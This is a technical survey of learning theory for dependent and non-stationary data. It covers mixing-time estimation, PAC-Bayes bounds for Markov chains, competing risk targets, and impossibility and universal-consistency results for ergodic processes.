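The problem is easier if the forecaster observes the full state of a Markov chain and knows how many states it has. In the coin example, the forecaster would see which coin was in use and would know that half the states had not yet appeared. A Markov chain also has a single set of transition probabilities that determines the dependence at every distance. From 100,000 wet and dry days, the forecaster can estimate the switching probability to within about 0.002 with 95% confidence. This implies that β(70) is below 0.0000002, a far more precise bound than any histogram of days 70 apart could give.

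For larger chains, researchers estimate the *absolute spectral gap* γ, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the transition matrix's eigenvalues other than 1. The chain of wet and dry days has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, so γ = 0.2. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from one path alone. It applies to *reversible* chains, which look the same run forwards and backwards, and the interval's width shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n.

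A later paper of the same title, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017), shows that a path of about 1/(πγε²) steps, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate γ within a relative error ε, where π is the smallest long-run state probability. It also shows that in some problems with s states, no method can estimate γ accurately until the path has visited each state about log(s)/γ times on average. For the slow two-state chain with q = 0.00001, πγ is 0.00001, so even a relative error of 1/2 takes a path on the order of 400,000 steps.

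Karagulyan and Alquier (2026) turned such an estimate into a risk bound in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*. A *PAC-Bayes* bound applies to a rule drawn at random from a distribution that the learner chooses after seeing the data. It includes a penalty that grows as this distribution moves further from one fixed in advance. They assume that the inputs form a stationary Markov chain and that each label depends only on the current input.

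To include chains that are not reversible, they use the *pseudo-spectral gap* γₚₛ. Let P* be the transition matrix of the chain run backwards. The pseudo-spectral gap is the largest value, over k, of the spectral gap of (P*)ᵏPᵏ divided by k. For M rules and losses between 0 and 1, the risk of ERM then exceeds its empirical risk by at most

√( 8(1 + ε)·log(M/δ)/(γₚₛn) · (1 + 1/(γₚₛn)) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is large enough for the chosen ε. For wet and dry days γₚₛ = 0.36, and there are four possible rules on two inputs. With 100,000 days, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.033, compared with 0.11 for blocking with 714 blocks. The bound also covers VC classes on a finite state space, because a class on s states contains at most m(s) different rules.

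The empirical version replaces γₚₛ with an estimate by Geoffrey Wolfer and Aryeh Kontorovich. It adds to δ the probability that the estimate is inaccurate, which is larger when some states are rare or γₚₛ is small. It also assumes that γₚₛ is at least n⁻ᵃ for some a between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, which excludes chains that mix too slowly for the sample size.

Karagulyan and Alquier tested the bound with threshold rules on simulated chains of 4 to 100 states and records of 10 to 10,000 steps. In their main example, with 20 states, both versions of the bound were useless for short records but informative and nearly equal for long ones. The bounds became unreliable when the gap was close to zero. The tests used a = 0.1, so at 10,000 steps the assumption requires a gap of at least 0.40.

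With infinitely many states, some states are arbitrarily rare, and estimating the gap requires much stronger assumptions. Karagulyan and Alquier consider a Gaussian autoregression with multiplier a and known noise variance 1. Its pseudo-spectral gap is 1 − a², the reciprocal of the variance of a single observation, so the average squared observation is enough to estimate it. However, the constants are large enough that for a = 0.5 and 100,000 observations, the guaranteed relative error with 95% confidence is still 54%.

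### Neural networks

VC bounds for neural networks on dependent data are far from informative. A network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of weights, and 714 blocks are too few even for dimension 100. Some newer bounds measure richness in other ways. Amorino and colleagues apply generic chaining to single-layer networks and obtain the usual rate for independent data, again with the effective sample size in place of the actual one. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks in 2017, but only for independent data. For deep networks on dependent data, Karagulyan and Alquier cite a 2025 paper by Alquier and William Kengne. Its bounds depend on unknown properties of the chain. The empirical Markov-chain bound was tested only on threshold rules.

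## Average risk and risk at the next step

Uniform convergence controls marginal risk, which averages over all the states a process can be in. A forecaster usually faces only one of those states. The notation rₜ(h) denotes the risk of a rule h at step t given the path before t. After n observations, the next-step risk of h is rₙ₊₁(h).

In the slow two-state chain, which moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.00002 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.00001, a constant rule's marginal risk is far from its next-step risk at every step. Of the two constant rules, "always 1" has the lower marginal risk, 1/3. But a run of zeros lasts 50,000 steps on average, and during it the next-step risk of "always 1" is 0.99998. During a run of ones it is 0.00001. The marginal risk is the average of these two numbers, weighted by the long-run share of time in each state.

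More data can make the next forecast worse. After a record of 1,000 zeros, ERM returns "always 0", which has a higher marginal risk than "always 1" but a next-step risk of only 0.00002. After many millions of labels, ERM usually returns "always 1". If the chain is then in a run of zeros, that rule errs at almost every step until the run ends.

### Forecasting far ahead and reading the recent past

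The two risks nearly agree when the process mixes and the forecast is for a distant time. If a forecaster knows the path up to today and predicts the label a steps ahead, the largest difference over all rules between the risk given the path and the marginal risk is, by the definition of β(a), at most β(a) on average over paths. In the chain of wet and dry days, the rule "always dry" has marginal risk 0.5. On a dry day, it errs with probability 0.1 for tomorrow and 0.45 for ten days ahead. In the slow two-state chain, the current state affects the risk for much longer. After a 0, the rule "always 1" still errs with probability 0.37 for 100,000 steps ahead.

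Some guarantees for risk given the past depend on such gaps. *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* describes one that converges only if the gap grows with the sample size, and another that averages the risk over future steps and converges only as the number of those steps grows. In both cases the limit is the marginal risk.

A forecaster who needs the next value can instead use rules that take recent values as input. On the slow chain, the rule "repeat the last label" has marginal risk of about 0.000013. Its next-step risk is 0.00002 after a 0 and 0.00001 after a 1, so no rule does better at any step. Only four rules predict from the last label alone, so by Adams and Nobel's theorem, ERM over these four eventually returns "repeat the last label". More generally, if the next value depends only on the last k values, the best function of those k values minimizes both marginal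 risk and next-step risk.

However, the class has to contain that function. In the earlier process, each binary value is the sum of the previous two, modulo 2, flipped with probability 0.01. Every rule that uses only the last value errs half the time, while the rule that adds the last two values errs 1% of the time. Rules that compare a weighted sum of the last two values with a threshold match this addition on at most three of the four possible windows. The best of them has marginal risk 0.255, and its next-step risk is 0.99 whenever the fourth window occurs. The class of all rules on k binary values avoids this problem, but its VC dimension is 2ᵏ, which is 1,024 for k = 10.

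### Mixtures of ergodic processes

Without ergodicity, marginal risk can also differ from the long-run error rate. The randomly chosen coin, for example, lands heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9 on every toss. If heads is label 1, the rule "always 0" has marginal risk 0.5, but its error rate converges to 0.1 or 0.9 on almost every path. The gap between empirical and marginal risk therefore tends to 0.4 instead of 0. "Always 1" also has marginal risk 0.5, so marginal risk does not distinguish the two rules. Yet after nine tosses, ERM picks the better rule for the coin in use with probability above 99.9%.

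This example is a simple case of the *ergodic decomposition*, which goes back to John von Neumann. An event about the whole path is *invariant* if dropping the first observation never changes whether it occurs. One example is the event that the long-run frequency of heads is 0.9. In an ergodic process, every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. The decomposition expresses any stationary process as a mixture of ergodic ones, called its *components*. The entire path follows a single component, chosen at random at the start. The coin process has two components, each a sequence of independent tosses.

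Adams and Nobel's theorem applies within each ergodic component of a stationary sequence. Frequencies over a countable class of finite VC dimension therefore converge uniformly in any stationary sequence, to limits that depend on the path. The risk of ERM then approaches that of the best rule in the class for the component that generated the data, without any information about the other components.

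The mixing coefficients of the mixture do not reflect this. Shalizi and Kontorovich prove that if the components are β-mixing and have probabilities π₁, π₂, …, then β(a) for the mixture tends to

π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + …

For the mixture of two coins, β(a) = 1/2, although β(a) = 0 for each coin alone. If the probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, β(a) = 1 at every distance a, because the infinite past determines that probability exactly. A blocking bound applied to this mixture is useless, even though each path looks like a record of independent tosses.

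### Learning from exchangeable data

A sequence is *exchangeable* if its joint distribution is the same in every order. Bruno de Finetti proved that the infinite exchangeable sequences are exactly the mixtures of independent sequences, like the coin process. Pestov (2010), in *Predictive PAC learnability*, points out that ordinary PAC learning fails for such data. In the most extreme case, the input is a single random point x, repeated forever. The learner sees the true label only at x, so its marginal risk may stay high. But it can predict the next label perfectly, because the next input is x again.

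Pestov therefore changed the target to next-step risk. Suppose the inputs are exchangeable and a rule f in the class supplies all the labels. A learner is *predictively PAC* if, for every ε and δ, one sample size makes its next-step risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f and every exchangeable sequence. The main theorem covers separable classes that have uniform convergence at a distribution-free rate for independent data. If s(δ, ε) independent examples are enough for uniform convergence, then s(δε, ε/2) exchangeable examples are enough for predictive PAC learning.

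The theorem requires more examples because the learner doesn't know which component the data come from. Given the component, the data are independent, so the learner's risk under that component is small except with some small failure probability. The next-step risk is the average of the risks under the possible components, weighted by their probabilities given the past. For some pasts, the components where the learner has failed could have a large total weight. If the overall failure probability is at most δε, Markov's inequality shows that this weight exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

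For a class of VC dimension 3 with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Pestov's formulas give about 1,860 independent examples and 4,210 exchangeable ones. Nearly all the difference comes from halving ε in the exchangeable formula. Pestov remarks that a modified proof can use a value close to ε instead, and asks whether the original sample size would be enough.

Statisticians had already changed the target in the same way for frequencies. As Pestov reports, Patrizia Berti and Pietro Rigo proved that the frequencies of half-lines in an exchangeable sequence converge uniformly to the marginal probabilities only if the data are independent. But the frequencies always converge uniformly to the probabilities for the next observation given the past. *Asymptotic Predictive Inference with Exchangeable Data*, by Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, studies when this convergence holds for other classes of sets, and how fast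 it is.

In the coin process, next-step risk converges quickly. The next-step risk of "always 0" is 0.82 after one head and 0.89 after two, and it tends to 0.9 on a path from the coin that favours heads. It converges because the component generating the path never changes and can be identified from the path.

### Conditioning on the component

When data are not exchangeable, next-step risk need not converge. Shalizi and Kontorovich object to it as a target because it keeps changing; even in a two-state Markov chain, it depends on the current state. Whether ERM does well at the next step then depends on rather arbitrary details of the process, and a learner that seriously tried to minimize next-step risk would have to learn the full structure of the process's dependence on its past.

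They propose *component risk* instead, a rule's risk under the component that the path lies in. This is the rule's long-run average loss if the learner keeps using it on the same path. For this target, if n observations bring the uniform gap below ε with probability 1 − δ for every component in a family, they do so for every mixture of those components, because the mixture's failure probability is an average of the components' failure probabilities, each of which is at most δ. Exchangeable data therefore need no more examples than independent data, which answers Pestov's question for the new target.

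The result also lets us apply the blocking bounds to mixtures whose components share an upper bound on β(a). Suppose the probability that each day's weather repeats the previous day's is drawn once, uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9, and then stays fixed. The mixture has β(a) = 1 at every distance, but each component has β(a) ≤ exp(−a/5). With 100,000 days, 714 blocks and VC dimension 3, the earlier margin of 0.28 therefore holds for component risk. If the components are arbitrary ergodic processes, no single sample size works for all of them, for the same reason that none works for ergodic processes in general.

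Component risk still ignores the current state. On an ergodic process it equals marginal risk, so it is no more useful than marginal risk to a forecaster in a run of zeros on the slow chain. Shalizi and Kontorovich reply that performance at a single step may be inherently unstable, and that a learner should want a rule whose average performance stays good indefinitely.

That answer is less convincing when the long run it relies on is far longer than anyone will use the forecasts. The earlier process that switches coins with probability one in a billion at each toss is ergodic, so it has only one component. The component risk of "always 0" therefore becomes 0.5, although a record of 100,000 tosses almost never distinguishes this process from one that never switches. The table compares the targets.

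| Process and current situation | Rule | Marginal risk | Component risk | Next-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow two-state chain, in a run of zeros | always 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.99998 |
| Permanent coin, after many tosses of the 0.1 coin | always 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Coin that switches once in a billion tosses, same record | always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.1 |

*On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (Dawid and Tewari, 2020) uses another target, the average of a rule's next-step risks along the path that occurred. This average is about 0.1 for both coins in the table, since it does not depend on what the coin does later.

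### Choosing a new rule at every step

Alexander Zimin and Christoph Lampert accept the moving target. In *conditional risk minimization*, the learner chooses a new rule hₙ after each observation, and succeeds on a process if

rₙ₊₁(hₙ) − (the lowest value of rₙ₊₁(h) over the class) → 0 in probability.

*Learning from Dependent Data* (Zimin, 2018) measures how much the past resembles the present by the *pairwise discrepancy* d(s, t), the largest value of |rₛ(h) − rₜ(h)| over rules h in the class. If d(s, t) is small with high probability for all large s and t, ordinary ERM succeeds. This covers independent data, where every discrepancy is zero, and exchangeable data, where the discrepancies shrink as the path shows which component it came from. The theorem requires a sequential version of the fat-shattering dimension to be finite. This condition is stronger than finite VC dimension, and threshold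 rules on the line do not satisfy it.

On the slow chain, the discrepancies don't shrink as the record grows, because each constant rule's risk after a 0 always differs from its risk after a 1 by 0.99997. The learner can still succeed by minimizing a weighted average of past losses. In a Markov chain, it gives equal weight to past steps that followed the same state as the current one, and no weight to the others. After a 0, it therefore uses only the steps that followed earlier zeros, and correctly chooses "always 0".

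For general processes, the learner must compute an upper bound on each discrepancy from the data, and it gives more weight to steps where the bound is small. Concentrating the weight on the most similar steps makes the average more relevant but noisier. If about m past steps closely resemble the present, the excess next-step risk has a noise term of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, and a further term for the remaining dissimilarity. The guarantee fails on paths where too few past steps resemble the present. For example, in a sequence of 100,000 fair and independent binary values, the last 10 values have about 98 earlier matches, but the last 20 usually have none.

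Exact matches are too rare when windows contain real numbers, so *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* weights each past loss by how similar its preceding window was to the current one. The weighted average converges to the next-step risk, uniformly over the class, if the process is β-mixing, the windows have a density bounded above and away from zero, and the next-step risk changes smoothly with the window. In simulations with 100 randomly generated hidden Markov chains, linear rules learned this way from 5,000 examples consistently beat ERM over a wide range of settings. Matching only the most recent example often gave a noticeable gain.

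This approach cannot be guaranteed to work along almost every path of every stationary ergodic process. Zimin derives from a result of László Györfi and colleagues that every learner fails on some binary process, even if it only has to choose a constant between 0 and 1 and is judged by squared error. With probability at least 1/8, its excess next-step risk exceeds 1/16 infinitely often, and each time its constant is more than 1/4 away from the true probability that the next label is 1. Zimin concludes that the class of these processes is not learnable, but the theorem does not quite show this for the definition above, because convergence in probability allows large errors to recur forever as long as their probability tends to zero.

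The assumption of a computable upper bound is the most open to objection. Zimin and Lampert (2018) concede that it may be impossible to verify on real data, but argue that the same is true of most assumptions about stochastic processes, including independence. Their method, MACRO, groups similar steps and trains a separate learner on each group. This avoids recomputing all the weights at every step, but guarantees only a fixed accuracy that depends on how similar the steps in a group are. On records of airline delays and videos of people making breakfast, Zimin found that MACRO classified more accurately than learners that ignored the current conditions, for a wide range of settings.

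### Drifting data and the discrepancy term

If the process is not stationary, there may be no marginal risk to converge to. The next-step risk is still well defined, and Kuznetsov and Mohri, in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-stationary Time Series*, bound it without assuming stationarity or mixing. The forecaster fixes weights q₁, …, qₙ for the past losses. The *discrepancy* is

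Δ = the largest value of rₙ₊₁(h) − [q₁r₁(h) + … + qₙrₙ(h)] over rules h in the class.

It measures how much worse a rule can do at the next step than it was expected to do, on weighted average, at the past ones. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, Δ is at most the weighted average of Zimin's pairwise discrepancies between past steps and the next one. For losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

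next-step risk ≤ weighted average of past losses + Δ + 2α + M·‖q‖₂·√(2·log(N/δ)),

where ‖q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights it is 1/√n. The number N counts how many functions it takes to approximate the losses of all the rules within α, along the branching paths that the process is likely to produce.

Counting over likely paths instead of all conceivable ones can make the count much smaller. Kuznetsov and Mohri consider a binary chain that repeats its last value with probability 2/3, and threshold rules with thresholds between 0 and 1. On the values 0 and 1, these thresholds give only two rules, so N = 2. Over all conceivable sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, the corresponding count is at least 2ⁿ.

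The discrepancy Δ can make the bound tight or useless, depending on the weights. One example is the slow chain with the two constant rules, when a run of zeros has lasted more than 1,000 steps. If the forecaster puts equal weight on the last 1,000 steps, Δ is 0, and with 95% probability the next-step risk of "always 0" is at most 0.086. If the forecaster instead puts equal weight on every step of a very long record, Δ and the average past loss of "always 0" are both about 2/3, so the bound exceeds 1.

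Unlike a mixing coefficient, Δ is unaffected by changes that do not alter the risks of the rules in the class. A related discrepancy in *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series* (2018) is zero whenever the class has only one rule, even if the data drift, because there is then nothing to learn.

Some non-stationary sequences, such as a Markov chain that starts away from its long-run distribution, drift towards a fixed distribution. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) proves uniform convergence and learning rates for approximate ERM on chains whose update is contractive, meaning that it brings different starting values closer together. The chain need not be irreducible or aperiodic. The earlier process in which each day's value encodes all the coin tosses so far has a contractive update but is not β-mixing.

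### When the discrepancy can be estimated

The forecaster cannot compute Δ, because it depends on the distribution of an observation that has not yet occurred. Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two parts. The first part compares the weighted record with the last s steps. The forecaster can estimate it by replacing each risk with the observed loss, which adds an error term that grows as the weights move away from equal weights on the last s steps. The second part compares the last s steps with the next one. The forecaster cannot estimate this part from data and has to assume that the distribution changes little, on average, over those steps. Kuznetsov and Mohri then choose the weights to keep the resulting bound small and fit a forecast by weighted least squares.

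The assumption adds an error that more data do not reduce. Suppose the probability of heads rises by 0.0001 with each toss, the tosses are independent, and the forecaster chooses between the two constant rules using the last s tosses with equal weights. Then Δ is about 0.00005s, and for δ = 0.05 the noise term is about 2.72/√s.

| Tosses used | Discrepancy Δ | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
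| 100 | 0.005 | 0.272 | 0.277 |
| 900 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.136 |
| 5,000 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.288 |

The sum never falls much below 0.136, no matter how long the record is. Its lowest value is proportional to the cube root of the drift per step, so the drift must be eight times slower to halve that value.

Zimin objects that a bound with such a constant term cannot show that a learner's next-step risk approaches the best in the class. No method can avoid the term when the data may drift in any direction. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound by Rakesh Barve and Philip Long for independent observations whose distribution moves by at most γ in total variation at each step. For a class of VC dimension d, the error is at least of order (dγ)^(1/3), the same cube root as in the coin example. Zimin and Lampert's methods avoid a constant term only when earlier conditions recur, as the states of a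 Markov chain do.

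## Learning without a fixed class

ERM approaches the best rule in its class, but that rule may be poor. Suppose inputs are uniform on the unit interval, which is divided into ten equal parts whose true labels alternate between 0 and 1. The best threshold rule then errs 40% of the time, although a rule outside the class never errs. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest marginal risk that any measurable rule can attain. A learning method is *consistent* for a process if its marginal risk tends to the Bayes risk as the sample grows.

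### Growing the class with the sample

A *histogram rule* divides the unit interval into k equal cells and gives each cell one label. For a fixed k, these rules shatter k points, one in each cell, but no larger set, so their VC dimension is k. As k grows, they approximate every measurable rule under every distribution. A learner can therefore run ERM over histogram rules and increase k with the sample size n.

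Two errors then compete. The best rule with k cells may be worse than the Bayes risk, and this error shrinks as k grows. ERM may also miss the best rule with k cells by up to twice the uniform gap, which for independent data is of order √(k/n). With k = √n both errors tend to zero for every distribution. *Structural risk minimization*, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, chooses k from the data instead. The learner picks the rule h, over all k, that minimizes

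Rₙ(h) + C·√((k + log(k/δ))/n)

for a suitable constant C. The second term is a bound on the uniform gap for k cells. With probability at least 1 − δ these bounds hold for all k at once, so the learner does nearly as well as if it had known the best k.

Both methods need a rate of uniform convergence, and ergodicity does not guarantee one. With 100,000 independent uniform inputs and 316 cells, each cell receives about 316 examples. If the process keeps its current example with probability 0.9999 at each step, the data contain only about 11 distinct examples, so about 305 cells are empty.

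For any single ergodic process, some schedule works. By Adams and Nobel's theorem, for each k there is a sample size N_k beyond which the gap for k cells stays below 1/k with probability at least 1 − 1/k. A learner that waits until N_k before using k cells is consistent, but N_k depends on the process. Ron Meir extended structural risk minimization to time series in 2000, but Shalizi notes in *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* that the method requires knowing the mixing rate.

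In the example with repeated inputs, the learner would notice the repeats and could wait. But Nobel (1999), in *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes*, proved that no way of adapting to the data works for every ergodic process. For classification, no measurable procedure is consistent for every stationary ergodic process of pairs (x, y) with binary labels. Nobel proved a similar result for estimating the *regression function* m(x), the expected value of y given x. No measurable procedure produces estimates whose expected distance from m tends to zero for every stationary ergodic process, even if x and y both lie between 0 and 1.

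### The reduction to density estimation

Nobel derived these theorems by reduction from a result on density estimation. Adams and Nobel (1998), in *On Density Estimation from Ergodic Processes*, proved that no procedure can estimate the density of a single observation for every ergodic process where that density exists.

Suppose some procedure could estimate the density of any ergodic process from enough observations. Split the unit interval into two halves, and take two ergodic processes, each confined to one half with density 2 there. After some number l of observations, the estimate is probably close to the correct density for both processes. Now take a process that starts in either half with equal probability and almost certainly stays there for far more than l steps, but eventually visits both. Its density is 1 on the whole interval, but its first l observations almost certainly look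 exactly like those of a confined process, so the estimate is probably close to 2 on one half and 0 on the other.

Adams and Nobel use *cutting and stacking* to construct a process in which this happens infinitely often. Intervals of equal length form a column, and each point moves to the interval directly above its own. Cutting the column down the middle and placing one half on top of the other extends the motion to more points. Once the two columns are tall enough, Adams and Nobel join them into one and cut it down the middle. The left halves of all the intervals then form one column and the right halves form the other, and the same error recurs on these thinner strips. The limiting process is ergodic with density 1, yet on almost every path the integral of the absolute difference between the estimate and the true density is at least 1/2 infinitely often.

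The frequencies of intervals still converge uniformly for this process, because intervals have VC dimension 2. The difficulty comes from strips that become thinner without limit, because no single class of finite VC dimension can fit them all.

It follows that no procedure can estimate even the total length of the set where the density is positive. Such a procedure could decide whether the density is 1 everywhere or 2 on some set of length 1/2. That decision would be enough to estimate the density, because the construction uses only countably many confined processes, and a statistician can tell apart the members of any countable family of ergodic processes.

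A classification method could be used to produce the impossible estimate. Let X₁, X₂, … be one of these processes, with density f. At each step, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. On heads, the learner receives the example (Xₜ, 1). On tails, it receives (U, 0), where U is a newly drawn uniform point. The examples form a stationary ergodic process. At an input x, label 1 has weight 0.6f(x) and label 0 has weight 0.4.

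| Density f at the input | Weight of label 1 | Weight of label 0 | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The best rule therefore gives label 1 exactly where f is positive. A rule that differs from it on a set of length ℓ has excess risk of at least 0.2ℓ. If a consistent learner existed, the length of the region it labels 1 would converge to the length of the set where f is positive, and averaging that region's length over the artificial tosses would give an estimate based on X₁, …, Xₙ alone. Since no such estimate exists, no consistent classification method exists. No consistent regression method exists either, because predicting 1 wherever its estimate of m exceeds 1/2 would give a consistent classification rule.

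Assuming mixing in the sense of ergodic theory does not help. Adams and Nobel remark that a modified construction uses only mixing processes, and adding independent tosses preserves mixing.

### Knowing more about the target or the process

A known bound on the slope of the regression function m can replace the missing convergence rate. *Regression estimation from an individual stable sequence* (2007) gives, for each constant L, a method that works for every ergodic process with |m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|. *Strongly consistent nonparametric forecasting and regression for stationary ergodic sequences* (2007) builds its estimate from the average label in each cell of a coarse partition, then adds a correction each time the cells are halved. If the slope of m is at most L, the correction at level k is at most of order L/2ᵏ, so the method truncates anything larger. All corrections beyond level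 K then add up to at most order L/2ᴷ, however slowly the frequencies in those cells converge, and the ergodic theorem ensures convergence at the K coarser levels.

Knowing something about the process can also let a learner succeed without a fixed class. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2007), in *Learning from dependent observations*, studied *support vector machines*, which minimize the average loss on the sample plus a penalty on the complexity of the fitted function. Reducing the weight on the penalty has the same effect as enlarging the class. They assume only that the process satisfies a law of large numbers, meaning that the frequency of each event converges to a constant, so the process need not be stationary. For every such process, some sequence of penalty weights makes the method consistent. By Nobel's theorems, no single sequence works for all of these processes, and the learner cannot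 in general find a suitable one from the data. If the α-mixing coefficients are known to decay polynomially, the learner can fix a suitable sequence in advance.

### Candidate models that are dynamical systems

A learner may also want to fit a whole path instead of a rule that maps inputs to labels. McGoff and Nobel (2016), in *Empirical risk minimization and complexity of dynamical models*, studied models made up of a continuous map T on a compact space of states and a continuous function f that turns states into observable numbers. From a starting state x, a model produces the sequence f(x), f(Tx), f(T²x), … ERM chooses the model and starting state whose sequence has the lowest average loss against the observations. For a suitable family of models and any ergodic observations, the chosen models converge to the set of best ones. A model is best if one of its stationary processes attains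 the lowest expected loss when paired with the observed process so that the two are jointly stationary.

The best fit may still reproduce noise, and McGoff and Nobel measure this danger by the *entropy* of the family. Let N(n, r) be the number of sequences of length n needed to approximate every sequence from the family within r at each step. The entropy is the exponential growth rate of N(n, r) as n increases, in the limit as r goes to 0. It plays the same role as the growth of the number of labellings in the 1971 condition for independent data.

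The family of sequences cos(2π(x + kθ)), for all starting points x and angles θ, has zero entropy because N(n, r) is of order n/r². McGoff and Nobel proved that when the observations are a stationary ergodic signal plus independent noise, ERM over a family with zero entropy converges to the models that are best for the signal itself, under a loss averaged over the noise. For squared loss and noise with mean zero, these are the models closest to the signal.

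High entropy can make ERM inconsistent. Suppose the models can produce every sequence with values ±θ, for θ between 0 and 1. If the signal is constantly 0 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct value is θ = 0. But some sequence with θ = 1 matches all the observations exactly, so ERM returns θ = 1 at every sample size.

### Forecasts judged by their average loss

Nobel's theorems concern marginal risk, and a forecaster who only wants a low average loss along the observed path can do better. In 1975 Thomas Cover asked whether a forecaster of a binary ergodic sequence who sees more and more of the past before one fixed time can learn the probability of the next value given the entire infinite past. Donald Ornstein found a method for doing this in 1978, and Paul Algoet extended it to more general values. *Nonparametric Inference for Ergodic, Stationary Time Series* (Morvai,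 Yakowitz and Györfi, 1996) gave a simpler method.

Cover's second question was whether forecasts made as time moves forward can approach the conditional probabilities with probability one. David Bailey and Boris Ryabko showed that no forecasting method achieves this for every ergodic sequence. But because the sequence is stationary, a method that solves the first problem has the same error distribution after t steps forward as it has with t past values in that problem. Its errors therefore tend to zero in probability, and Leo Breiman's extension of the ergodic theorem shows that their average along the path tends to zero with probability one.

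Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai later obtained such forecasts by combining many simple forecasters, which differ in how many past values they use and how finely they divide them. The combined forecaster gives each a weight that falls exponentially with its past total loss. Suppose it follows one of N forecasters at each step, chosen at random with these weights, and losses lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed sequence of outcomes, with probability at least 1 − δ, its total loss over n steps exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

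√(n·log(N)/2) + √(n·log(1/δ)/2).

With 1,000 forecasters, 100,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 975, or about 0.01 per step. This bound requires no assumptions about the process, so the forecaster can try many levels of detail without knowing how quickly any frequency converges. The argument uses the ergodic theorem only to show that the best of the simple forecasters approaches the optimum. *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series* (2014) cites Algoet's proof that no strategy can have a lower long-run average loss than the best forecast from the infinite past.

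In the construction behind Nobel's theorems, a path stays on one set of strips for a very long time. A forecaster who assumes the path never leaves these strips is wrong about the marginal distribution but incurs almost no loss until the path moves on, and then adapts because it keeps seeing the true labels.

### Labels that are a function of the input

Hanneke (2021), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, dropped stationarity but assumed that each label is f*(Xₜ) for some fixed, unknown measurable function f*. The learner aims to make its average future loss along the path tend to zero with probability one, for every f*. *Inductive* learners see n labelled examples and then fix their rule. *Self-adaptive* learners continue to see inputs without labels and may revise the rule. *Online* learners also see each label after predicting it.

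For bounded losses, an inductive or self-adaptive learner can succeed on a process exactly when the process satisfies Condition 1. The condition requires that, for any sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … with no point common to all of them, the expected upper limit of the frequency of Aₖ along the path tends to zero as k grows. Otherwise the path keeps entering new regions, where the labels seen so far give no information about f*.

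Every stationary process meets Condition 1, ergodic or not. For example, the rotation by √2 − 1 meets it from a random starting point but not from a fixed one. From a fixed start, the positions are all different, so the sets Aₖ = {Xₖ, Xₖ₊₁, …} have no common point, but each has long-run frequency 1. The frequencies of arcs are the same in both cases, but from a fixed start f* can assign any labels to the positions. Restricting f* removes this obstacle. Kulkarni, Posner and Sandilya proved in 2002 that one online method succeeds for every continuous f* whenever the inputs stay within a bounded region of Euclidean space.

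Under Condition 1, the inductive method can depend on the process, as the schedule N_k does. Hanneke proved that if the inputs come from an uncountable complete separable metric space, no single inductive method succeeds on every process that meets Condition 1. A single self-adaptive method does, using the unlabelled inputs to replace the missing rate. For each class in a sequence of increasingly rich classes, it compares how often each pair of functions disagrees on the first n inputs with how often the pair disagrees on all inputs so far. It then chooses the richest class in which the two frequencies nearly match for every pair. A rule's errors are its disagreements with f*, so the match indicates that the training error is reliable.

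In the example with 11 distinct inputs, two histogram rules that differ only on the empty cells agree on the whole training sample. They disagree on about 97% of later inputs, so the learner uses fewer cells.

Hanneke extended the results to noisy labels, for certain losses, if the labels are conditionally independent given their inputs and the best prediction for each input does not change over time. The labels in the reduction above do not meet these conditions, because the inputs with label 1 follow a deterministic path, so neighbouring inputs help to reveal an input's label.

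Hanneke also proved that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no test can reliably determine from data whether a process permits learning in any of the three settings.

### The online problems and their answers

Online learning is possible for more processes than inductive learning. Let Xₜ be log₂ t rounded down. The first million inputs take only 20 different values, so a learner that remembers the label of each value makes at most 20 errors on them. An inductive learner fails because eventually every input is larger than any in its sample. Hanneke showed that online learning requires *sublinear visits*, meaning that for every division of the space into countably many measurable cells, the number of cells visited in T steps grows more slowly than T. Hanneke offered $5,000 for settling whether a single online method succeeds for every process that allows online learning, and $1,000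 for settling whether sublinear visits are sufficient.

Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, answered yes to both for bounded losses. The method predicts the label of the nearest stored input and deletes a stored example once it has served as nearest neighbour twice. The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, which never deletes examples, fails on some learnable processes because certain examples serve as nearest neighbour again and again and cause many errors. If losses can be arbitrarily large, learning is possible only when the path almost surely visits finitely many different points. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) proves that plain memorization succeeds in all those cases.

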